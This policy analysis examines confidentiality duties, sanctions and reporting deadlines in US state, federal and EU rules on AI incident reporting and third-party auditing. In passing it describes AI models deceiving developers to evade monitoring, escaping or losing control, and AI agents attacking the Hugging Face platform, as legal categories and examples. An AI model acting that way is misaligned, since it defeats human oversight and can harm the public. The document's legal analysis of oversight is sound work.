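# Enforcing confidentiality and integrity rules in AI incident reporting and third-party AI auditing

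## What can go wrong, who can be sanctioned and which tools exist

In AI incident reporting, a developer notifies a public authority of a serious safety event. In third-party AI auditing, a person or body outside the company checks its AI systems or safety practices. Both were mostly voluntary until around the middle of this decade, when lawmakers began to make them legal duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires these companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, and Illinois adds a yearly outside audit, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes as a first for a US state. In September 2026 California enacted two more laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, about auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives'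 *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would bring incident reports, audits and the licensing of auditors under the US Department of Commerce. The European Union's AI Act also imposes reporting duties and requires outside checks for some systems.

AI incident reporting and third-party auditing both depend on people handing over information that could hurt them. A developer that expects its report to leak has a reason to write as little as possible, and an authority cannot rely on an audit if it does not trust the auditor. Lawmakers therefore impose confidentiality duties, which forbid people who hold information from disclosing it except as the law allows, and integrity rules, which require auditors to be independent, competent, truthful and discreet.

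### Two routes for sensitive information

Incident reports travel from the developer to an authority. SB 53 counts four events as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and the thing a thief would want), and death or bodily injury follows;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true, which in this law means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised criminal conduct or escape from control;
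- the developer loses control of a model, with death or bodily injury as the result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. A rival, a short seller or a hostile intelligence service would still pay for a plain statement of how someone got access to a leading model's weights. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which may well concern models that the public does not know exist. The office or the state Attorney General may pass incident reports on, and under the FRONTIER Act every state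 attorney general who opts in would also receive them.

Audit material goes from the developer to the auditor, and from there to an authority or the public. The auditor can receive a large amount of it. An Illinois auditor is entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part. The FRONTIER Act would add access to staff and systems. The rules differ on who sends out the audit report. In Illinois, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. Under the federal bill, the auditors of the very largest developers would send their assessments to the government and the developer simultaneously. The Illinois process leaves more room for suppression because the developer makes the redactions.

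### Five breaches

A developer can fail to report an incident, or report it falsely. This harms the people exposed to the same fault, the authority that could have warned them, and other developers whose models may share the weakness. Almost none of them has a contract with the developer about reporting. A business customer might, but it can't sue until it learns of the incident, which the breach conceals. If a statute imposes the duty to report, an attorney general can sue even where nobody can prove a personal loss.

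An official who leaks a report can expose a developer's trade secret or a security flaw that the developer has not yet fixed. The leak can also harm the public if it helps an attacker or leads other developers to report less. Contract law offers little remedy because the developer must file the report and normally has no agreement with the authority. The official could not personally pay for the damage, and governments have various immunities from suit. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would restrict incident reports to staff with a specific need to know, but it sets no penalty for officials who break that rule. Any punishment would have to come from the general law on public employees.

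An auditor can leak a client's secrets. Contract law matters most for this kind of breach, since the developer will have made the auditor sign a non-disclosure agreement. It is still a poor remedy, because damages cannot restore secrecy and the weights of a frontier model could be worth many times everything the auditor owns. To win, the developer may have to explain in litigation what the secret was and what it was worth. If the leak shows how to defeat a safeguard, the people it endangers are not parties to the agreement and cannot enforce it. The agreement can also restrict the auditor too much. The developer usually drafts it, and a broad enough confidentiality clause could keep an auditor from warning the authority about something dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would allow developers to impose confidentiality terms on licensed auditors only if the terms are "narrowly tailored".

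An auditor can have a hidden conflict of interest, such as shares in the developer it audits, a job offer from that developer, or reliance on one customer for most of its income. This harms everyone who relies on the report, as well as honest competitors who lose the work. Only the developer has a contractual claim against the auditor, but it often knows about the conflict and benefits from it, so it has little reason to sue.

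Auditors cannot always avoid depending on their clients, and this dependence is not always corrupt. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the work used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a model), which OpenAI provided free, and that the investigators used a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. Readers can discount the findings for this dependence only because it was disclosed.

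An auditor can sign a false or careless report, certifying tests that it never ran or ran badly. The victims are again the people who rely on the result. The developer has a contractual claim for bad work, but a developer that wanted an undeserved pass has no reason to bring it. Outsiders would have to sue without a contract, and the FRONTIER Act would block most of those claims. It would make a licensed auditor immune from claims for losses from the catastrophic risks of a model that it had assessed, unless the claimant proves by clear and convincing evidence that the auditor's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The likely reason is that few organisations would take the work if one missed flaw could expose them to a billion-dollar claim. That is a fair worry, but the immunity means that the threat of losing the licence has to provide most of the deterrence that lawsuits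 provide in other professions.

### The tools

Four of the tools control where information goes and what people may do with it.

- A confidentiality duty forbids a person who holds information to disclose it except as the law allows. Early drafts of AB 1405 barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, though the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has no express ban.
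- An exemption from public-records law lets an authority refuse when a member of the public asks for a document. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act.
- An evidentiary privilege keeps a document or statement out of court proceedings. With one in place, a victim who sued a developer could not use the developer's own incident report as evidence.
- A use limit bars an authority from using a report for certain purposes. It might let a regulator study a near miss and warn other companies, for example, while forbidding it to fine the developer on the strength of the report.

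Drafters can easily confuse these tools. An exemption lets an agency refuse a journalist's request for information, but it does not forbid the agency's employees to call the journalist and disclose it. A privilege prevents a victim's lawyer from obtaining or using the information, but the regulator can still impose a fine.

The other five are sanctions.

- A fine is a sum of money paid to the state. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.
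- Suspension is the temporary loss of a registration, designation or licence. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California must write procedures for suspending designated auditors, and lapses in cybersecurity are among the matters those procedures must cover.
- Cancellation, also called revocation or termination, is the lasting loss of the same status. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke an auditor's licence if a material change compromised the auditor's independence from the AI industry.
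- Debarment excludes a person or firm from public contracts or other defined work for a stated period, whether or not it holds a licence. An auditor caught hiding payments from a client might lose the right to bid for government testing work for three years.
- Criminal liability exposes a person to prosecution, with prison as a possible result. Anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, which could halt work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, would face up to ten years.

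Fines can be imposed on anyone with money, but suspension and cancellation apply only to those who hold a status, which in the laws covered here mostly means auditors.

### What an auditor can lose

The state can withdraw only a status or permission that an auditor already holds. Registration, designation, licensing and accreditation confer different things, and statutes use these terms inconsistently.

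Basic registration puts an auditor on a list without certifying its quality, and removal only takes it off the list. Under California's AB 1405, registration is in effect a licence. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without it, so an auditor removed from the registry can no longer do that work there. (A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.) The entry requirements are low, as applicants supply business details, a description of their services and methods, and any credentials they hold, and the statute sets no entrance test. Licensed accountants are treated separately. If one breaks the rules, the registry's agency notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own powers.

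SB 813 lets the state designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO), which certifies that it has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary, and the statute does not oblige any developer to hire an IVO. An organisation that loses its designation can therefore carry on auditing, so long as it stays on the AB 1405 registry where that law applies. Whether the loss would hurt depends on how much clients come to care about designation, which nobody can know before the state has designated any IVOs. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy organisation, told CIO Dive that she expects an ecosystem with more required or expected audits. If she is right, designation will become more valuable, and the threat of losing it will be a stronger sanction.

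The FRONTIER Act would forbid anyone to act as an IVO without a licence. It would also require very large frontier developers to retain a licensed IVO. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. An IVO that lost its licence could no longer act as an IVO for any of these developers.

Accreditation comes from a specialist body, often outside government, which attests that an auditor meets a technical standard. A regulator can make accreditation a condition of entry, but only the accrediting body can withdraw it. Under AB 1405, registrants only have to list the accreditations they have.

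Illinois has none of these. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that SB 315 requires audits but creates no system for licensing or overseeing auditors. The state could presumably pursue a developer that hired an unfit auditor, but the auditor would have no license for the state to revoke.

### The main instruments

Who each law can penalize depends on what it regulates. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so their penalties concern developers.

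The federal bill aims to override state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees. California's two auditor laws might survive, because the override covers obligations on developers and these laws bind auditors, but a court would have to settle that.

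| Instrument | Status | Whom it can sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force; signed September 2025 | Developers |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registration compulsory from January 2029 | AI auditors |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; designation rules due by January 2028 | Designated IVOs |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | Developers |
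| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Developers |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties apply in stages | Developers and other companies that supply or use AI systems; notified bodies (outside assessors of some high-risk systems) |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Developers; licensed IVOs; anyone bound by an emergency order |

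## Keeping incident reports and audit material confidential

Anyone drafting a confidentiality rule has to decide what information to protect, whom to bind, who else may receive the information, which exceptions to allow, and what happens to someone who leaks it. The American frontier AI laws cover in some detail what to protect and who may pass reports to whom, but they contain almost nothing on leakers, which weakens their other confidentiality provisions.

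### What to protect

California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: critical safety incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and reports from whistleblowing employees. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify any limit on public access, and the Legislature's justification was that these documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold the details of an unfixed flaw. But the exemption covers the whole report and never expires, so it also applies to a five-year-old report about a flaw that everybody has fixed, for which the Legislature's reason is a poor one.

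New York's RAISE Act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public disclosure, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from the insurance publisher IRMI. Illinois requires audits, so its *Public Act 0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, also exempts any unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that come into the state's possession. The act exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" too, but this reference appears to be a mistake, because Section 30 is a general clause about how the act fits with other laws and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislators meant it, but an employee deciding whether to contact the state should not have to rely on that.

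The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, has a larger gap. Section 5 exempts licensed auditors' assessment reports and supporting materials from the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Section 4, which deals with incident reports, requires a way to submit them "confidentially" but has no such exemption. If a journalist requested an incident report, the Commerce Department would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions to withhold it. The most useful of these covers confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that this exemption applies at least where a company keeps the information private and the government has promised to do so too. Most of an incident report would probably stay secret on that basis, but the remaining uncertainty may lead company lawyers to put less in writing.

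Even the section 5 exemption may be defective. A statute passed since 2009 can exempt material from FOIA only if it cites the specific paragraph of FOIA that allows such exemptions, but the bill cites FOIA as a whole. Congress could fix both problems with a couple of lines.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act covers any information that people obtain while carrying out their tasks under the act. It protects interests including trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and audits, public and national security, and the conduct of legal proceedings. The American exemptions mostly apply to "reports", so they might not cover an official's notes of a phone call with a developer's security team. Article 78 also allows authorities to request only the data they strictly need and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it. A drafter could easily copy these limits, which reduce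 the amount of confidential information an authority holds and could leak.

### Whom to bind

The American laws use a "need to know" rule to stop an agency's own staff from talking, but California's rule is narrow. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". Illinois copied the phrase and applied it to the state Attorney General as well. Read literally, neither state's rule covers a report about the theft of a model that the company was already selling, even if the report would help someone steal another model. The FRONTIER Act's rule is better because it covers every report that comes in through the official channels.

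All three texts put this duty on the office or its head, and none forbids individual employees to disclose anything. An employee who opens a file out of curiosity and tells a friend at a hedge fund what it says may break the office's internal policy, but it is hard to identify a provision of SB 53 that the employee has violated. Article 78 of the EU AI Act binds the European Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and any other person involved in applying the act. That would include an outside expert hired by a regulator for a week to examine a model.

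### Who else may receive a report

Incident reports are useful only if they reach people who can act on them, so all these laws allow the reports to be passed on to some extent. In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before sharing a report, either office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has the same rule for incident reports.

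New York gives its officials more freedom. The text published by the New York State Senate lets the responsible office share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other governmental entities at its discretion, taking account of factors such as the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate. IRMI reports that the office may consider the risks to trade secrets and security but does not have to. The New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists wider access to incident reports among the law's improvements on California's. Wider access may well help an agency that has to protect a power grid, but each new recipient also increases the risk of a leak.

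Confidentiality therefore depends on whether a report stays exempt from disclosure after it is shared. New York expressly keeps a report exempt from the state's public-records law when it is sent to another governmental entity. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, and the California Legislature, one of the listed recipients, is subject to a separate Legislative Open Records Act that SB 53 does not mention. No state can control what happens under another government's law, so a copy that California sends to the federal government comes under FOIA.

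Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in would receive both incident reports and the assessments that licensed auditors write. If all fifty opted in, fifty state offices would hold an account of how someone stole a model's weights, each under a different public-records law. The Commerce Department could make rules for sending the reports securely, but the bill doesn't require state offices to keep them confidential once they arrive. A more cautious bill would let states opt in only if they gave a written confidentiality undertaking and had a law protecting the reports. The EU has a similar rule for foreign regulators. Under Article 78, the Commission and member states may share confidential information with them only where the two sides have agreed arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

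Article 78 also has an exception, absent from the American texts, that preserves the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings. SB 53 permits sharing within government but has no clause on warning the public or other developers about a particular fault. A California official who learned that two other companies shared one developer's weakness would have to work out whether the law allowed warning them.

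### What happens to an official who leaks

None of the American AI laws sets a penalty for an official who leaks. The EU AI Act does not either, though it allows fines on notified bodies. Whether an official who leaks is punished therefore depends on general law, which varies a good deal.

| AI law | Penalty in that law for a leaking official | General law that might apply |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | A misdemeanour, if the official disclosed confidential information for money |
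| Illinois SB 315 | None | The crime of official misconduct, if a prosecutor can show that some law forbade the disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | None | The state ethics code, with a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for a knowing and intentional breach |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | None | The federal Trade Secrets Act, for federal staff only |
| EU AI Act | None | Staff rules for Commission officials; national secrecy and employment law for others |

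The Trade Secrets Act (18 USC 1905) is the strongest of the American provisions. Under it, a federal officer or employee commits a crime by disclosing, without legal authority, business information they obtained through their work. The Act covers a company's processes and operations as well as its trade secrets, so it would cover most incident reports. A convicted official faces a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and must lose their job.

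The act has three weaknesses as protection for incident reports. Staff in a state attorney general's office are not federal employees, so the bill would send reports to thousands of people whom the act does not cover. The act does not cover private auditors either. Only a prosecutor can enforce it, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot sue under it. A company can ask a court to block an official release that the act forbids, but this does not help once a newspaper has published the report.

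The state rules have odder limits. California's misdemeanour applies only if the motive was financial gain, so it would cover an official who sold a report to a short seller but not one who gave it away. In Illinois, a prosecutor would need a law that forbade the disclosure. The AI act binds the office but not the people in it, so the charge might fail.

Leaked material can do damage even if it contains no trade secrets. The accounting firm KPMG, for example, used leaked lists of the audits its regulator planned to inspect. An AI regulator will keep similar plans, and exemptions that cover only what developers submit would not protect those plans.

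### What an auditor has to keep quiet

California came close to giving AI auditors a statutory duty of confidentiality. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, preserves an earlier version of the bill. Under that version, an auditor could disclose a client's confidential information only with written authorisation or in one of these cases:

- to comply with a subpoena or summons that a court could enforce;
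- to defend itself in a legal proceeding that the client had started;
- to answer an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator;
- to sell or merge its practice, under a written non-disclosure agreement;
- to consult another enrolled auditor, or to undergo peer review;
- where state or federal law specifically permitted it.

The list closely resembles the rule that California already applies to accountants. The enacted text on CalMatters has no such clause, and the legislative digest there shows the words about confidential information struck out. The earlier version imposed a duty of confidentiality but set no penalty for breaking it. The enacted version omits that duty, although it makes any violation of the law grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General.

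The remaining protection depends on the auditor's profession. Licensed accountants can satisfy the law's integrity standards by following their own profession's rules, including the state's accountancy regulations and the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Those rules forbid accountants to disclose a client's confidential information without consent, with some exceptions. An accountant who leaks such information could therefore lose their licence to practise, while a machine-learning specialist who does so breaks no professional rule.

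The developer would have its contract and trade secret law to use against the specialist. Federal law punishes the theft of a trade secret with up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue. These laws work much better against an auditor who sells a secret than against one who leaves a laptop on a train, because theft requires intent. For carelessness, the developer would mostly have to rely on the contract. As with any claim over a lost secret, the case would be hard to prove and the damages could be more than the auditor can pay.

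California may be able to close the gap without a new statute. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow any additional standards on "integrity" and "professional conduct" that the Government Operations Agency adopts. The agency could presumably adopt a confidentiality standard by regulation, which would then be enforced through the existing power to remove auditors.

It should not simply restore the old wording, though. The dropped clause let an auditor answer a regulator's inquiry but had no exception for an auditor who wanted to report a danger unprompted, and a regulator cannot inquire about a danger it has never heard of. The whistleblower rule in AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees when they report that the auditor is breaking the rules, but not when they report that the client's model is dangerous. The Defend Trade Secrets Act shields individuals from liability under trade-secret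 law when they tell a government official in confidence about a suspected violation of law, but a model can be dangerous without violating any law.

#### Locked rooms and black ink

Illinois relies on the developer to protect its own secrets. A large frontier developer may impose security protocols on its auditor, with the stated aims of protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security and public safety. The Illinois General Assembly's examples are limits on taking notes, copying, and keeping or removing materials; review on the developer's premises; and confidentiality requirements. These protocols probably prevent leaks better than any penalty, because an auditor who reviews a file on site and leaves without a copy has little material to lose.

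The same protocols can undermine the audit. An auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes, and nobody can check later whether the work was sound. California requires registered auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. If a firm checked one developer's compliance with both states' laws in a single visit, protocols that are lawful in Illinois could prevent it from keeping the documents California requires. Illinois also does not expressly require that the protocols be proportionate, or that the auditor report how they limited the work. The audit report must describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed, which may or may not reveal those limits. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed auditors to describe any material limit on their access. A drafter who allows such protocols should add that requirement,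 and probably also require the notes to stay on the premises under seal rather than be destroyed.

Redaction raises a similar problem. Illinois officials receive only the developer's redacted copy of the audit report, and if they ask for access to the report itself, that also comes "with redactions". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, concludes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The legislators seem to have expected the state to hold some unredacted reports, since they exempted them from public-records requests, but they gave the state no express means of getting one. The Attorney General might obtain one by suing the developer, though the evidence needed to justify the lawsuit may be in the redacted passages. The developer must still keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

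Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Commerce Department and the U.S. Attorney General could see a licensed auditor's full report and supporting materials on request. If an official thought the public version hid too much, Commerce would have 30 days to review the redactions, reading the original in private if necessary. This arrangement is better, but more people would handle the confidential material, so the bill needs a penalty for leaking, which it lacks.

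### The Patient Safety Act as a model

American health care has had a penalty of this kind since the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act encourages hospitals and doctors to send accounts of errors and near misses to "patient safety organizations", outside bodies that analyse them and advise on prevention. It calls this material "patient safety work product", makes it privileged in most court proceedings, and requires the people who hold it to keep it confidential.

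Anyone who knowingly or recklessly violates that duty by disclosing identifiable work product faces a civil penalty for each act. The statute set the maximum at $10,000, and inflation adjustments have raised it to more than $15,000. The Department of Health and Human Services' Office for Civil Rights, which also enforces medical records privacy, enforces the duty.

Several features are worth copying. In general, anyone who receives work product has to protect it as the sender did. Penalties apply only to "knowing or reckless" disclosure, so a clerk who makes an honest mistake is not liable, but one who ignores obvious precautions can be. A civil penalty also requires less proof than a criminal conviction, and an agency can impose it without a prosecutor. The exceptions are specific. For example, a holder may disclose material with the consent of every provider it identifies, or in a form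 that identifies nobody. Material may also be disclosed for use in a criminal case if a judge first examines it in private and finds that it contains important evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere.

Its enforcement record is less encouraging. The department does not appear to have announced any penalties under this provision since its rules took effect in 2009. Hospitals and their advisers may keep the secrets well, but it is at least as likely that few people complain, because a hospital whose report has leaked seldom knows who leaked it. Without cases, nobody can tell how much the fine deters. For AI, the fine would also be far too low in the situations that matter most. Someone offered a million dollars for the details of a leading lab's security failure would treat $15,000 as a business expense. The provision's structure is sound, but a fine for AI leaks would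 have to reflect what the information is worth.

A drafter should not copy the act's definition of protected material either. The act was written for voluntary reports, and it excludes records that a provider keeps separately from the reporting system. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the act to withhold adverse-incident records that state law required it to create. AI incident reports are compulsory, so the same definition might leave them with no protection.

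### Courts and guesswork

Litigation can force the disclosure of a confidential report. On 27 August 2006, a Comair airliner tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people aboard. Victims' families sued, and their lawyers asked for reports that Comair's pilots had filed under a voluntary safety programme, which encouraged crews to admit mistakes. A federal statute restricted what the Federal Aviation Administration could release from such programmes, but it did not create a privilege against disclosure in litigation, and in 2008 the court ordered Comair to produce the reports.

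SB 53, the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act leave a developer in Comair's position. Their public-records exemptions protect the copy in the government's files, and California's general law of evidence may let an agency resist a subpoena for it, but a victim's lawyer can demand the developer's own copy. A judge can order the lawyers to keep it confidential, but the developer will write the report knowing that its opponents may read it to a jury.

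Deciding whether to add a privilege is hard because it would disadvantage the people the model has hurt. As a compromise, the Patient Safety Act protects the account that a hospital prepares for analysis but leaves the patient's medical record available to the court. A comparable rule for AI would protect the incident report but leave the system logs, internal messages and test results open to discovery. Victims would have to reconstruct what happened, which is expensive, but the developer could not hide the facts by putting them in a report.

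Confidential information can also leak through yearly summaries. California, New York and Illinois will each publish "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents, or send it to their elected leaders, beginning in 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively. Anonymizing and aggregating reports works in medicine because there are thousands of hospitals. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers may be able to work out which one an incident involved. Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers, as the federal bill would.

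If the list has eight companies and the yearly report mentions one loss-of-control incident during internal use, an outsider has a one-in-eight chance of guessing which company had it. Each of the seven other companies can rule itself out, and if one of them also knows that four others were not running a suitable model at the time, only three candidates remain. Statistical agencies often refuse to publish a figure based on fewer than three firms, because with only two, each can subtract its own number and learn the other's. AI incident statistics will often be based on fewer than three firms.

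Descriptive detail makes a developer easier to identify. Anyone who had heard of the attack on Hugging Face would recognize OpenAI in a sentence about AI agents attacking a platform that hosts models. Adding more states does not help much, since the same developers will report the same incidents to all of them. It may even hurt, because a reader could compare three differently worded summaries and combine the details.

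### Does secrecy hide danger from the public?

Users and bystanders are usually the people most at risk from a faulty model, but under these laws they may be the last to hear about it. A state could know for a year that a popular model had deceived its developer to escape monitoring, and the public could not obtain the report. Supporters of confidentiality have several replies, some stronger than others.

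SB 53 and the Illinois act protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, plus the responsible state agency in Illinois, but not reports to newspapers. California also exempts the employee's report from public-records requests, and Illinois evidently meant to do the same. Whistleblowing therefore helps the state learn what a developer has concealed but does little to inform the public. DLA Piper notes that New York's act lacks these protections.

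Bans on false statements help stop companies from misleading the public about incidents they have reported confidentially. In California and Illinois, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that had reported a loss of control to the state could hardly tell its customers that its controls had never failed, but it could still say nothing about the incident.

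Aggregate reports give the public some information, but when there are only a few incidents, the details that would help readers learn from one often also let them identify the company. If the authority removes those details, the public is left with little more than a count of incidents, which is of little use.

Delayed publication is the most convincing answer, but none of the American laws applies it to individual incident reports. Computer security researchers have used it for years. When they find a flaw, they tell the manufacturer privately, allow a fixed period for a repair, often 90 days, and then publish. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar in the most serious cases. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional emergency order against a model, lasting at most 45 days, without publishing it, but would have to publish the final order, with redactions where necessary.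 This would give the developer time to deal with the danger before the public learned of it.

An incident-reporting law could work in the same way. The authority would publish an account of each incident once the developer had fixed the fault, or after a set number of months, and would have to give written reasons for waiting longer. It could leave out anything that would still help an attacker. Withholding the company's name would achieve little, since there are so few candidates that the press would soon identify it. But a developer that expects publication, even if delayed and edited, has a reason to write a less detailed report or to decide that the incident did not qualify.

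## Getting developers to report: penalties for silence and protection for candour

Lawmakers can push a reluctant developer to report an incident by punishing silence or by promising that nobody will use the report against the company. The AI laws punish silence but offer almost no such protection. Aviation regulators, who have collected self-reported errors for fifty years, rely much more on protecting those who report.

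Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and injures someone, and the developer's staff had ignored the company's published safety framework. In California, breaking the framework can cost the company up to $1 million, and failing to report the incident can cost up to $1 million more. If the company reports, the Attorney General may use the report to prove the first violation, so reporting could cost $1 million. Staying silent could cost $2 million, but only if someone finds out. At those maximums, silence has the lower expected cost if the chance of discovery is below one half.

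A use limit would change the result by barring the state from fining a company based on its own report. Reporting would then cost nothing in fines, so even a small chance of discovery would make silence the worse choice. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and bad press, which may worry a large company more than any fine. A use limit that binds only the regulator would not protect the company from these.

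Rights against self-incrimination can limit what a reporting law may require. In the United States, these rights protect individuals but not corporations, so a statute can order a company to describe its own wrongdoing and then punish the company for it. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, that the Commission may not compel a company to give answers that admit an infringement. A developer might make the same argument against an AI incident report, though it would probably fail if the report were limited to facts.

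### Deadlines, fines and missing use limits

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Maximum fine for not reporting | Use limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovering the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Determining that an incident happened, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
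| Illinois SB 315 | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not specified; under the Code of Practice, learning that the model was involved | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
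| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Becoming aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | Set by each member state | None |

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed California's rule for New York, which gives companies 15 days to report and imposes no duty until an incident has definitely occurred. Legislators negotiated her down to 72 hours, starting from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Under California's rule, a company that suspects an incident can keep investigating, and its lawyers can keep questioning whether one occurred, without the 15 days starting.

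The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a report within 72 hours of a determination "or" within 72 hours of the facts that support a reasonable belief. A developer could argue that meeting either deadline is enough, and so wait for its own determination. A court would probably reject this argument because it would make the second deadline pointless. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids the problem by using only the reasonable-belief trigger, and other states should copy that version.

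The first report can be very brief, and all three states let the developer amend it later. This weakens the fair objection that 72 hours is too short to work out what a complicated system did. A stronger objection is that early reports will include false alarms. An authority can handle a few false alarms from a handful of companies, but the companies may be more concerned about having them on file.

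All three states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined for failing to do so. A small laboratory that trained a frontier model and hid a fatal accident would violate SB 53 without facing a fine under it. The federal bill would apply its fine to any frontier developer.

New York's original fines were ten times higher. A first violation could have cost $10 million and a later one $30 million until the legislature amended the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would go the other way by counting each day. A company that stayed silent for 30 days after its deadline could owe $30 million, and in the sum above it would pay to report even if the chance of discovery were only about 4%. (Whether fines on this scale frighten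 the largest developers is a separate question.)

#### Who reads the report

The American laws let incident reports reach the officials who sue developers. In Illinois, the developer must send its report to both the Attorney General and the emergency management agency, and only the Attorney General can seek the fine. New York's responsible office must consider passing reports to the state attorney general. Under the federal bill, a state attorney general who opted in could begin drafting a lawsuit as soon as they had read a report.

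None of these laws forbids that. New York preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, as IRMI notes, but this defence applies only after a lawsuit has begun. The law firm Cooley warns that the audits Illinois requires could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation, and it advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in them. The same warning applies to incident reports, and a company that takes this advice will have a lawyer edit its report before an official sees it.

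The lack of a use limit matters most in the federal bill, because that bill would override the states' own incident-reporting duties. If Congress passed it as drafted, no state could fix the omission by adding a use limit to its own scheme.

#### The European duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and to national authorities where appropriate. The article gives no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI and several other developers have signed, supplies them:

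- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.
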